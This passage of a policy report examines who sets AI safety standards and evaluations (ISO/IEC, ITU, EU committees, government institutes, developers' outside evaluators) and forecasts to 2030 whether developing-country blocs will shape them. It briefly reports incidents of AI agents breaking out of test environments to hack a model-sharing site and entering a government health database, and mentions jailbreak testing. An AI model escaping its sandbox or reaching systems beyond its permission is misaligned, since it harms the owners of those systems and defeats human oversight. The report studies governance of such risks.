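The European Union relies on its own committee, JTC 21, which the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC run together. Its voting members are the standards bodies of EU countries and some neighbours, so no African, Latin American or South Asian body has a vote. Its standards matter outside Europe because, once the European Commission formally accepts one, any company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the EU's AI Act. A Kenyan firm that sells medical AI in Germany would find these standards hard to ignore. JTC 21 can adopt ISO/IEC texts as its own, so a vote in SC 42 sometimes counts indirectly in Europe. JTC 21 approved its first AI standard in 2026, according to *A summer of AI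 summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings briefing and meeting summary (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Around the same time, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

Every state has a vote at the ITU. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) lists more than 470 AI standards and related publications, finished or in preparation. Most cover topics such as AI in telephone networks, video coding and smart cities. A few are closer to safety, including work on the security of AI agents and a way to benchmark generative AI for telecoms. None of this work gives the ITU a role in the tests that leading developers run before releasing a model.

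The ITU's head, Rwanda's president and the chief executive of Salesforce also launched an AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026. Its members include the leaders of Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. This gives small states unusual access, but the commission has no formal power, and its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

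### The network of government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced models. In November 2024, ten members founded an international network of these institutes in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only lower-income member, and it joined without a dedicated institute. China was not a founding member.

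The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. Britain coordinates the network. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but no member can compel another member or a company to do anything.

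One of those exercises is the best evidence so far on languages. In early 2025 Singapore's institute led a test of two open-weight models (models anyone can download) in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Kenya took part. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). Both an AI grader and people marked the answers.

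Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI grader varied by language and by type of harm. The institutes concluded that testers need translations that fit the local culture, not literal ones, and clearer instructions for human graders. Kenya also took part in a later exercise in 2025, which applied the same cooperative approach to AI agents, with tasks on leaking sensitive information, fraud and hacking.

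The language test seems to have changed how some institutes design tests, but there is little sign that it changed anything else. Both models were already public, so the result could not affect their release, and no government in the network is known to have made Swahili or Telugu results a condition for selling a model. The network would have had less reason to include Swahili without Kenya as a member, but Kenya joined by invitation, not because a bloc demanded it.

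### American and European authorities

In the United States, decisions about AI safety standards and tests are moving between agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements. It signed these with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a separate voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't mention testing, puts the Treasury and the security agencies in the lead, and gives the standards agency a consultative role.

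Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System," October 2026). Foreign governments had no part in either decision, though their citizens and companies were customers. According to Tanner and colleagues, many countries in an American-led supply-chain group were still asking for reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

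The White House has since sought voluntary commitments from AI companies, which signed its Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord is between the US government and US companies, and it gives other governments, such as those of Kenya and Bangladesh, no formal way to contribute.

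American states have imposed more binding duties on AI developers than the federal government has. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, November 2026, "New York RAISE Act"). Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits, which start in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, July 2026, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI"). An Illinois legislator therefore has more formal say over how outsiders check the largest developers than the Nigerian government does, although Nigerians will benefit to some extent because a company is unlikely to make a separate, less carefully built model for them.

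The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and lets the Commission's AI Office run its own evaluations. Poorer states had one small chance to influence the law, when the EU notified the draft to the World Trade Organization and members could comment. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers and has no legal power to demand access.

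### Developers and the evaluators they admit

Developers still largely decide which dangers to test their own models for, what score counts as too high, and which outsiders may examine them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, access much like that of its own employees. According to Anthropic's "An update on independent evaluators", the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, November 2026, "Our first phase of embedded assessments"). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays.

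These deals give outsiders a much closer view than any UN body has. But they are private contracts, neither company chose an evaluator from a developing country, and a bloc has no procedure for objecting. The nearest precedent is ICANN, where the governments' committee at least had a right to an explanation when the board rejected its advice.

| Who decides | How | What poorer states have |
|---|---|---|
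| ISO/IEC committee on AI | National bodies vote after experts draft | A vote, for those that join |
| ITU | One vote per state, usually consensus | A vote |
| European committee on AI standards | European bodies vote | Nothing directly |
| Network of government institutes | Voluntary cooperation | A voice for Kenya, as a member |
| US federal and state authorities | National and state law, voluntary agreements | Nothing |
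| EU and UK authorities | EU law; British agreements with developers | Comments on EU drafts through the WTO |
| Developers and their evaluators | Company policy and contracts | Nothing |

The table gets less favourable to poorer states as it gets closer to the point where someone could delay a release.

### The American and Chinese positions

In March 2024, the Biden administration sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which set out principles for safe and trustworthy AI. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus (Sullivan 2024, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). But the administration also resisted giving the UN a central role in governing AI, as Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* reported that year. The current US policy of keeping AI out of the UN is therefore partly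 a stricter version of the earlier one.

In February 2026, when the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. In September, President Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (quoted in Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). The United States prefers groups that it leads, such as Pax Silica, which covers supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths and had 24 signatories by June 2026.

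China says the UN should be the main channel for AI governance and presents itself as the partner of developing countries. It sponsored the Assembly's 2024 resolution on capacity-building. It is also setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it plans to base in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Experts at the Brookings meeting noted that no Western and few African countries had joined, and thought the organization offered more symbolism than commitments. They thought China had done more for poorer countries by releasing models that anyone can download.

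China is a useful ally for a bloc that wants training, money or an equal voice. It is less obviously useful to a bloc that wants outside tests of advanced models, because some of those models are Chinese. Neither government has offered to let an international body test its companies' models before release.

The two groupings also divide the Group of 77. Five of the ten partners that joined Pax Silica in June 2026 (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama) belong to the bloc, and El Salvador co-chaired the UN's AI dialogue less than two weeks later. A state that depends on Washington for access to AI models has a reason to stay quiet when the bloc presses Washington about those models.

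### Capacity-building, a panel and a forum

Poorer states' first AI result at the UN was the capacity-building resolution the Assembly adopted without a vote in July 2024. China sponsored it, more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, and the United States accepted it. Under the UN draft, which excluded military uses, states "should enjoy equal opportunities in the design, development, deployment" and use of AI. The resolution created no programme or budget, so it scores 1. In December 2025 the Assembly's review of the World Summit added a mandate for AI fellowships and a research programme, according to the ITU's report. If these reach more than a few people, the score would rise to 2.

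The Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI originated in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments that governments adopted in September 2024. The UN General Assembly created both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting open to governments, companies and civil society. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* notes that officials meant the Dialogue to complement other initiatives, not to centralise them.

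This result scores 2, like the Internet Governance Forum, which also gave states a place to talk but no power to decide. It is weak evidence of a bloc's strength, because the EU and the UN's own leadership also wanted the panel and the Dialogue. The future of both is also uncertain, because the panel has a three-year remit and the Assembly has so far mandated only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

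The AI panel may matter more than the Dialogue. In the climate talks, small island states could cite the report of a scientific review inside the UN process when they argued for 1.5°C. The AI panel's preliminary report found that the United States and China hold roughly 75 and 15 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and the Group of 77 was citing its findings within days. The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. That probably protects the panel, but it means the Group of 77 has to work out for itself what to ask for.

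India offered a different route in February 2026, when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. The summit was the fourth in a series that Britain began in 2023, and the first in a developing country. India moved the agenda from catastrophic risk towards access and use. Around 90 governments and organisations endorsed a non-binding declaration on sharing AI's benefits. Several leading developers and Indian firms also pledged to strengthen evaluations across languages and local contexts. This is quite close to what a developing-country bloc might want from an evaluation regime, but the pledge is voluntary and names no languages, scores or deadlines.

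The summit scores 1. India set the agenda as host, with a large market and its own AI companies behind it, so the demand did not come from a bloc. The pledge would count for much more if a developer published failure rates in languages such as Hausa and Bengali and delayed a release because of those rates.

### What the Group of 77 asked for in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue, held on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Over 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand, and Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, found that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. They describe the United States as absent from the event or on its edge. "On its edge" is accurate, since a White House adviser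 spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay delivered, calls AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and makes four requests. The meeting ended with the co-chairs' summary of the discussion, which governments did not negotiate.

| What the Group of 77 asked for | What it had by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Capacity-building as a permanent part of cooperation, including institutions, technology transfer and fair access to data | The summary calls sustained investment and capacity-building essential. It commits nobody to pay |
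| Voluntary financing put into operation | A report by the Secretary-General on the options, written before the meeting. No fund |
| A Dialogue that connects discussion with projects and expertise | A proposal to link existing initiatives and a hub for partnerships. A second session in 2027 |
| Closer coordination among the panel, the Dialogue and UN agencies | The panel reports to the Dialogue. UN agencies share a public directory of over 800 AI projects, which they had begun before Geneva |

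UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four points of convergence, which come close to the bloc's own language on divides in computing power, data and skills. The bloc did well on wording but got nothing new on money, so the attempt scores 1. The World Summit followed the same pattern. Financing was the only demand that would have cost rich states anything, and the bloc had already softened it by asking only for voluntary contributions.

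The bloc's statement supports safe and trustworthy AI, transparency and human oversight, but it makes no demands about technical standards or how models are tested. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) did ask for developing countries to take part in setting "AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation frameworks", and for a Global Fund on AI. Civil society groups from the South went further, calling for a global moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights and for a shared public computing facility, according to Lean's *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (2026). Neither the South Centre nor the civil society groups can submit a proposal on the bloc's behalf.

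The bloc's silence has at least two plausible reasons. In the consultations, governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, while most other participants put safety first. A ministry with no laboratory may reasonably want one before it debates what score a model needs to pass. The bloc also speaks together with China, so if it demanded outside testing, it would have to include Chinese models or explain why not. It is hard to tell from the statement which reason weighed more.

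The closest thing to a technical proposal came from Costa Rica, which suggested that willing states agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and multilingual evaluation methods. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports the idea because these technical steps don't need agreement between Washington and Beijing. It also argues that common evaluation methods would spare developers in poorer countries from paying for certification several times. It acknowledges that the Dialogue can't bind the United States or China, so such an agreement would affect them only if their companies found it convenient. No bloc has taken up the proposal, so it doesn't yet count as a win or a loss.

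Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers have already documented many of the harms on the agenda, and that the UN should now press for mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits. They are right that another meeting adds little evidence, but the Dialogue cannot enforce limits. Their smaller suggestion, to give regulators model terms for public purchasing and disclosure, does not require the UN to have enforcement power.

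### AI at the ITU's conferences

At the ITU's 2018 plenipotentiary conference, governments could not agree on the scope of its AI work and adopted no resolution, according to Public Knowledge, although the United States and Europe had both proposed one. In 2022 they passed Resolution 214, based largely on American, Canadian and European drafts. The resolution directs the ITU to continue its AI work on telecommunications "within its mandate and core competencies", as quoted in Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary*.

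A developing country took the initiative in November 2025, when Egypt proposed a resolution on AI in telecommunications development at the ITU's development conference in Baku. Egypt negotiated it through 12 formal sessions and addressed the concerns of regional groups. The resolution directs the ITU's development arm to give technical assistance and training, mainly to developing countries. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* calls it a "binding recommendation", which is misleading because it instructs the agency's staff and obliges no government or company. According to the same report, Egypt also got AI onto the agenda of a development study group that it will chair from 2026 to 2029.

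According to the ITU's report, the work under the Baku resolution consists of training through its online academy, data tools for planning networks, and a chatbot that answers questions using ITU documents. This work is useful but small. The agency was also asking its council for more AI funding. The attempt scores 2 for this programme. A strict coder would give it a 1, because some of the activity would have happened anyway and Egypt, not a bloc, made the proposal.

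For the plenipotentiary conference in Doha a year later, governments filed six proposals to amend Resolution 214. The African Telecommunications Union, the Arab states, the Europeans and Australia each proposed modest changes, as did China, India and Viet Nam jointly. The American proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", deleted references to shared concerns, and barred the ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an opinion article by a critic of the proposal.

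The AI priorities that the conference adopted, as Gibson lists them, are for the ITU to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support the development of international AI standards, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes this as an expansion of the agency's AI work. The Americans therefore don't seem to have got the most drastic version of what they wanted, and the published priorities still use the term "AI". But the Final Acts are not public, and they could contain a restriction on governance or ethics that press releases don't mention.

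The Doha text scores 1 for now because it endorses standards in general but contains no specification that a developer would have to follow. It might also count as a successful block if the records show that the African and Arab groups formally opposed the American ban, and if the ban stays out of the resolution for five years. That would suggest that states that cannot impose tests on American companies could at least keep open the one standards body where each of them has a vote.

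None of these cases has reached level 3, and none was a bloc's demand for a particular test or technical rule, so we can't yet tell from AI cases how such a demand would fare. The scores are provisional, and the count of 29 demands excludes these cases.

Table: six AI results and their provisional scores.

| Result | What poorer states wanted | Level so far | Who pressed for it |
|---|---|---|---|
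| UN resolution on capacity-building, 2024 | Cooperation on AI skills and equal opportunities | 1 | China, with over 140 co-sponsors |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | A forum and a source of evidence open to every state | 2 | The Group of 77, the EU and the UN's leadership |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Wider access and tests that fit local languages | 1 | India as host |
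| Geneva dialogue, July 2026 | Permanent capacity-building and financing | 1 | The Group of 77 and China |
| ITU development resolution, Baku, 2025 | Technical assistance with AI | 2 | Egypt |
| ITU priorities on AI, Doha, 2026 | A continuing ITU role in AI and help with skills | 1 | African and Arab groups, China, India and Viet Nam, among others |

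## Forecasts for AI safety standards and evaluations to 2030

No bloc has yet asked for a particular AI test, so forecasters have to estimate both whether one will and whether it would succeed. The six questions in the table cover the period from 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2030. A bloc is a standing group, such as the Group of 77 or the African Group, or at least ten mainly low- and middle-income states that make the same request in writing. A bloc may include China, but a request from China alone doesn't count. A major developer is a company with one of the ten strongest models in a public ranking when it makes the change.

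| Question | It resolves "yes" if |
|---|---|
| UN or ITU wording | The UN General Assembly or an ITU conference adopts a text on AI with a specific provision that a bloc had requested |
| Capacity fund | A UN-run fund for AI capacity in developing countries has received at least $300 million |
| Technical standard | ISO, the IEC or the ITU publishes a standard on testing AI that includes a test, measure or condition that a bloc proposed and the earlier draft lacked |
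| Vote on tests | Developing states have votes in a body whose tests an advanced model must pass before release in the United States, China or the EU |
| Block or delay | A bloc formally objects to a draft AI safety text among governments, and adoption comes at least a year late or never |
| Company testing | A major developer changes which tests it runs, or which result stops a release, and its own documents or those of the negotiators credit a bloc |

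The $300 million is a tenth of what UN Secretary-General António Guterres requested for a global AI fund in February 2026, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026).

Each forecast starts from a rate calculated from the count of past attempts, then adjusts it for stated reasons. The ranges cover the forecasts that other reasonable adjustments would give. They are not statistical intervals, which would be wider.

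### Reasons to expect more than the past rate

Developers want users in India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, and those countries' governments can require a test before a model is sold. The American telephone regulator used its control over a market in a similar way in 1997 to cut payments for international calls. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 countries together have 100 million users, who each bring a developer $2 a year, or $200 million in total. Testing the model in 20 languages at $100,000 each would cost $2 million, or 1 percent of that revenue, so the developer would have good reason to agree.

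But the 20 countries would first have to pass matching laws, because a company can withhold a new model from a country that acts alone. That would probably hurt the country's students and firms more than it would hurt the company.

India is the member best placed to act alone. It hosted the 2026 AI summit, and endorsements of the New Delhi declaration rose from 88 to 91 when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined (Asianet Newsable's *New Delhi AI Declaration grows to 91 signatories with 3 new nations* (2026)). But endorsing a declaration takes little effort, and when India needed other ministries to return a form in support of its phone registry, too few did. India also has its own AI companies and may prefer terms that suit them. If it won a change from a developer by itself, that would be evidence about large markets and would not settle any of the six questions.

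Open-weight models let poorer states test the technology themselves, which they couldn't do in most earlier disputes. A laboratory in Nairobi can download such a model, measure how often it fails in Swahili and bring the results to a standards committee without asking the developer. Those results could make a proposal much harder to dismiss. They can't delay a release, because nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded, and the decisive tests of closed models happen inside the company.

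Safety is another argument for including every country. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes two incidents. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. AI systems can do this in any country, whatever its income, so rules that cover only some countries leave gaps.

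But the same article reports a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. Governments that host the main developers may settle the most urgent safety issues between themselves. Safety rules need the states where companies build or run dangerous models to take part, and few of the Group of 77's members are among them today.

### Reasons to expect less

Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and nearly all are American or Chinese. Two governments could therefore agree on rules that cover most of the risk, which was never possible for greenhouse gases. Developing-country coalitions can still change rules when there are few decision-makers. ICANN is a single organisation, and two of the three demands that coalitions made there changed a rule. But unlike ICANN, no AI developer has a duty to respond to governments' advice.

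A bloc has no say over developers' contracts with outside evaluators, so it might do better to offer the evaluators something they lack. At the ITU's AI summit in July 2026, a Chinese state research academy called on organisations worldwide to pool evaluation tools and benchmarks. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at the Brookings meeting generally agreed that independent testing should extend beyond government institutes. A shared African or South Asian laboratory could join such an effort without a treaty, but it would still need a developer's permission to test a model before release.

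The South Centre wants governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource. Companies have already collected much of the public text in the larger languages, so that demand may come too late. New test questions in Hausa or Bengali, written by native speakers and kept secret until the test, would be a better bargaining asset, because a company can't train its model on questions it has never seen.

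The American refusal is plainer than in most of the earlier cases. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The refusal matters much less for wording, since the United States let consensus texts on AI through in the UN's digital review of December 2025 and at the ITU's Doha conference. American policy could change when the next president takes office in January 2029, but that leaves only 23 months before the deadline. Even then it may not change, since in the climate talks the United States opposed liability for climate damage under presidents of both parties.

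The speed of AI progress is probably the hardest difference from earlier cases to address. According to the UN's scientific panel, the software tasks that AI agents can handle double in size roughly every four to seven months. Blocs' successful rule changes took a median of five years, enough time for about nine to fifteen doublings. A specific test agreed in 2027 would be obsolete long before another five years had passed. A bloc can partly avoid this problem by asking for rules that stay relevant longer, such as rules on which languages a developer must cover, who sees the results and how often a committee must revise the tests.

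### The technical standard, worked through

The closest historical comparison for a change to an AI testing standard is the set of demands that would have altered technical rules. Four of those seven demands succeeded, if the rejected phone registry counts as a failure. If three more defeats went unrecorded, the record would be 4 out of 10. Adding half a success and half a failure to adjust for the small sample gives 4.5 ÷ 11, or 41 percent.

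The next two adjustments use odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because multiplying odds always gives a result that converts back to a probability between 0 and 100 percent. A 41 percent chance means odds of 0.69.

A demand for tests in more languages would cost rich states little. In the full count, low-cost demands changed a rule in 5 cases and failed in 4, while all demands together succeeded in 10 and failed in 19, so the odds for low-cost demands were more than twice as high. But half the technical cases already involved low-cost demands, and the cases were sorted by cost in hindsight, so a multiplier of 1.5 seems enough. Poorer states also have few engineers on the drafting committees, which lowers the odds. A multiplier of 0.7 for this is a judgement, and another forecaster could defend 0.5.

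0.69 × 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.72, which is a probability of 42 percent.

That is the chance of acceptance once a bloc has made the demand. The chance that some bloc files a suitable proposal early enough seems to be about 65 percent. Costa Rica has already proposed multilingual evaluation methods, and the ITU's regional groups exist partly to prepare joint proposals. But the G77 statement in Geneva made no requests about tests, and most governments rank capacity-building ahead of safety.

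The committee would also have to finish the standard by the end of 2030. Of the nine rule changes with a known starting date, four took four years or less, which gives a 45 percent chance. Drafting committees can be quicker than diplomatic conferences, and the phone registry went from registration to refusal in under three years, which supports a slightly higher estimate of 50 percent.

| Step | Central | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
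|---|---|---|---|
| A bloc makes the demand early enough | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| The committee accepts it | 42% | 25% | 60% |
| The standard comes out by the end of 2030 | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| All three | 14% | 4% | 34% |

A second demand, from another region or in another body, would add to the total. If one follows half the time and has the same 21 percent chance of acceptance and timely publication, the calculation becomes:

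0.65 × [1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.5 × 0.21)] = 19 percent

This calculation treats the two demands as independent, but they would share many delegates and opponents and would often fail together. The forecast is therefore 17 percent, with a range of 5 to 35 percent.

Most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone will try and whether there is enough time. If a bloc filed a good proposal now, the forecast would rise to about 26 percent.

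### Wording

The count's rate for non-binding words is too inflated to use, so this forecast starts from how often the General Assembly produces text on AI, which it has done every year since 2024. For example, Media Rights Agenda's *UN Member States Pledge to Narrow Digital Divides, Strengthen AI Safeguards* reports that the 2025 digital review encouraged partnerships to build AI skills in developing countries. If each year had only a 70 percent chance of another such provision, independent of the other years, the chance of four years without one would be 0.3⁴, or under 1 percent. But a political rupture in one year would affect the next, so the forecast for at least one is 97 percent, with a range of 93 to 99.

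A vote in November 2026 suggests how little such a win can mean. The Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan opposed it, and at least 55 of the Group of 77's 134 members did not vote for it. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue.

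A stricter question is whether the Assembly or the ITU will adopt the text without a vote, which would mean that the United States at least tolerated it. The chance of such an adoption is about 90 percent.

### A fund

Five demands in the count sought substantial new money and have had at least five years to get it: the ITU's development sector, the Digital Solidarity Fund, the loss and damage fund, climate finance and the shipping levy. Only climate finance produced a fund that passed $300 million within about seven years of the first request, the Green Climate Fund, which began to fill around 2015. One success in five gives an estimate of 25 percent, or odds of 0.33. A UN advisory body recommended a Global Fund on AI in 2024, so that proposal will have had roughly seven years by the end of 2030.

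Those odds should fall by half because the United States is unlikely to contribute while its current policy lasts, and its absence discourages others. Halving them again seems fair because the bloc has asked only for voluntary payments, and in July 2026 the South Centre was still calling the fund "proposed".

Companies might supply some of the money that governments won't. A report by the UN Secretary-General sets out voluntary ways to raise money, including one in which large technology platforms would donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of relevant transactions, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. At the higher rate, the platforms would need $600 billion in eligible transactions to raise $300 million, and $6 trillion to raise the full $3 billion. At the lower rate, they would need five times as much. These sums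 are possible, but the Digital Solidarity Fund relied on a voluntary 1 percent contribution and closed after four years. The possibility of company donations raises the odds by a fifth at most.

0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.10, which is a probability of 9 percent. The range is 3 to 20 percent.

A small fund is much more likely, with about a 25 percent chance that a UN-run AI fund receives at least $30 million. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, identifies access to AI technology as the one recurring theme in Geneva on which the Dialogue could produce commitments. In July, Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building (Global Issues, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*, 2026). Such a network may mostly offer courses and visits, which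 would not count towards either threshold.

### A vote on tests

Three past demands called for governments to share authority over a system that private bodies or the United States controlled: the transfer of internet oversight, enhanced cooperation and the ITU's powers over the internet. None succeeded, so the estimated success rate is 0.5 ÷ 4, or 13 percent (odds of 0.14).

Those campaigns argued over systems that already existed. But no international body decides which tests an AI model must pass, and four years is little time to negotiate one, so the odds should fall by about 70 percent. The remaining odds should fall by half because neither the United States nor China has offered to submit its companies' models to outside authority. That leaves odds of 0.02, or a forecast of 2 percent, with a range from under 1 to 6 percent.

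Forum shifting is the most plausible route to a larger number. Brazil and Cuba are among the founders of China's World AI Cooperation Organization (The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Eight more countries joined soon after the signing, and most members come from Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Developing states could well have votes in the organisation. The question would still resolve "no" unless China required models to pass the organisation's tests before release, which would give other governments a say over Alibaba and Moonshot.

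### Blocking or delaying

Two of the three attempts to block a text in the count succeeded, and a one-year delay is easier to achieve than the five years those cases required. But these are well-known cases, which may overstate the success rate, so 60 percent is a reasonable estimate of a bloc's chance of success once it opposes a text. Finding a text to oppose is harder, because the United States is usually the one resisting UN proposals on AI.

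A bloc might object if rich states proposed limits on the open-weight models that its members use, or testing duties that small local firms could not afford. Such rules could also look like an attempt to keep advanced AI in few hands. In CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey by an American foreign policy think tank, 43 percent of respondents said that a binding treaty would concentrate AI capabilities. There is perhaps a 25 percent chance that somebody proposes such rules and a bloc formally opposes them. Multiplying that by 60 percent gives a forecast of 15 percent, with a range of 5 to 35.

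The Security Council, which held its first meeting on the risks of advanced AI in September, offers developing countries an unusual way to influence global AI rules. A resolution needs nine of 15 votes, and seven of the ten elected seats go to Africa, Asia and Latin America, so those seven members could block a resolution by abstaining together. But they seldom vote together, and one of the seats sometimes goes to Japan, which is not a developing country. An American, Chinese or Russian veto would probably stop a resolution before their abstentions did.

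### Company testing

Only the Marrakesh Treaty changed what powerful states did, which gives a starting estimate of 5 percent, or odds of about 0.05. The odds double because testing in more languages would cost a developer very little. They are multiplied by 1.5 because a company can change its tests in weeks without a parliament's approval, and by 0.7 because no bloc has made the request. The forecast is therefore 10 percent, with a range of 3 to 22 percent.

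Much of the uncertainty here is about what would cause a change. At least one major developer will quite likely (perhaps 75 percent) publish more safety tests in African or South Asian languages by 2030, because it wants customers there and better graders make the work cheaper. If that happens, probably nobody will be able to show that a bloc caused it. If changes caused by India's government alone also counted, the forecast would be about 25 percent.

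### How published forecasts compare

There seems to be no published forecast of whether a developing-country bloc will get what it wants on AI, but several forecasts are relevant to whether there will be an international body to vote in. The main source is Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions.

In December 2024, the 69 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA, for oversight of transformative* (2023) gave a 50 percent chance, with a range of 20 to 65 percent, that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would exist before 2030. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) was about the crowd's forecast for a new international AI safety organisation with at least three G7 members before 2029. That forecast stood at about 46 percent in September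 2025. In August 2025, 22 forecasters in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* gave a much lower chance to a treaty to control or monitor AI development that includes both the United States and China, at 16 percent by 2030 and 25 percent by 2035.

These numbers differ from the 2 percent chance of a vote on tests because the questions are different. Three G7 countries could found an organisation that only publishes research. A body whose tests bind the main developers would probably need both Washington and Beijing, so the 16 percent is the more relevant figure. Given what American officials said in 2026, 10 percent seems more realistic now. If such an arrangement had a 25 percent chance of setting tests that models must pass, and a 60 percent chance of giving poorer states votes, the chance of a vote on tests would be 0.10 × 0.25 × 0.60, or 1.5 percent. This is close to the 2 percent reached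 from past cases, which is mildly reassuring, though both estimates rely on the same judgement about American policy.

More than 80 percent of the 350 foreign policy experts in the CFR survey also thought AI governance would be fragmented by 2035. They saw a deal between the United States and China as the most likely route to a binding agreement, and only those two countries would have a vote on it.

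Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel that forecast when a major government would restrict the release of a model. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, and it did not need an international body to do so. Before 2030, many poorer states may mainly have to decide how to respond to such decisions, which leave their citizens without a model they were using.

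### Events that should move the forecasts

The next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will coincide with a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact and draw on a new report from the scientific panel. The speeches will be less informative than whether a donor names an amount, whether the Group of 77 mentions tests in its statement, and whether governments extend the Dialogue's mandate beyond that session.

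A new Secretary-General takes office in January 2027. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) call the choice critical for AI governance in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*. The appointment will probably matter most for the fund, which Guterres championed, and very little for what companies test. The ITU's 2028 standards assembly will be the last before the 2030 deadline, so a proposal first made there would leave about two years to finish a standard.

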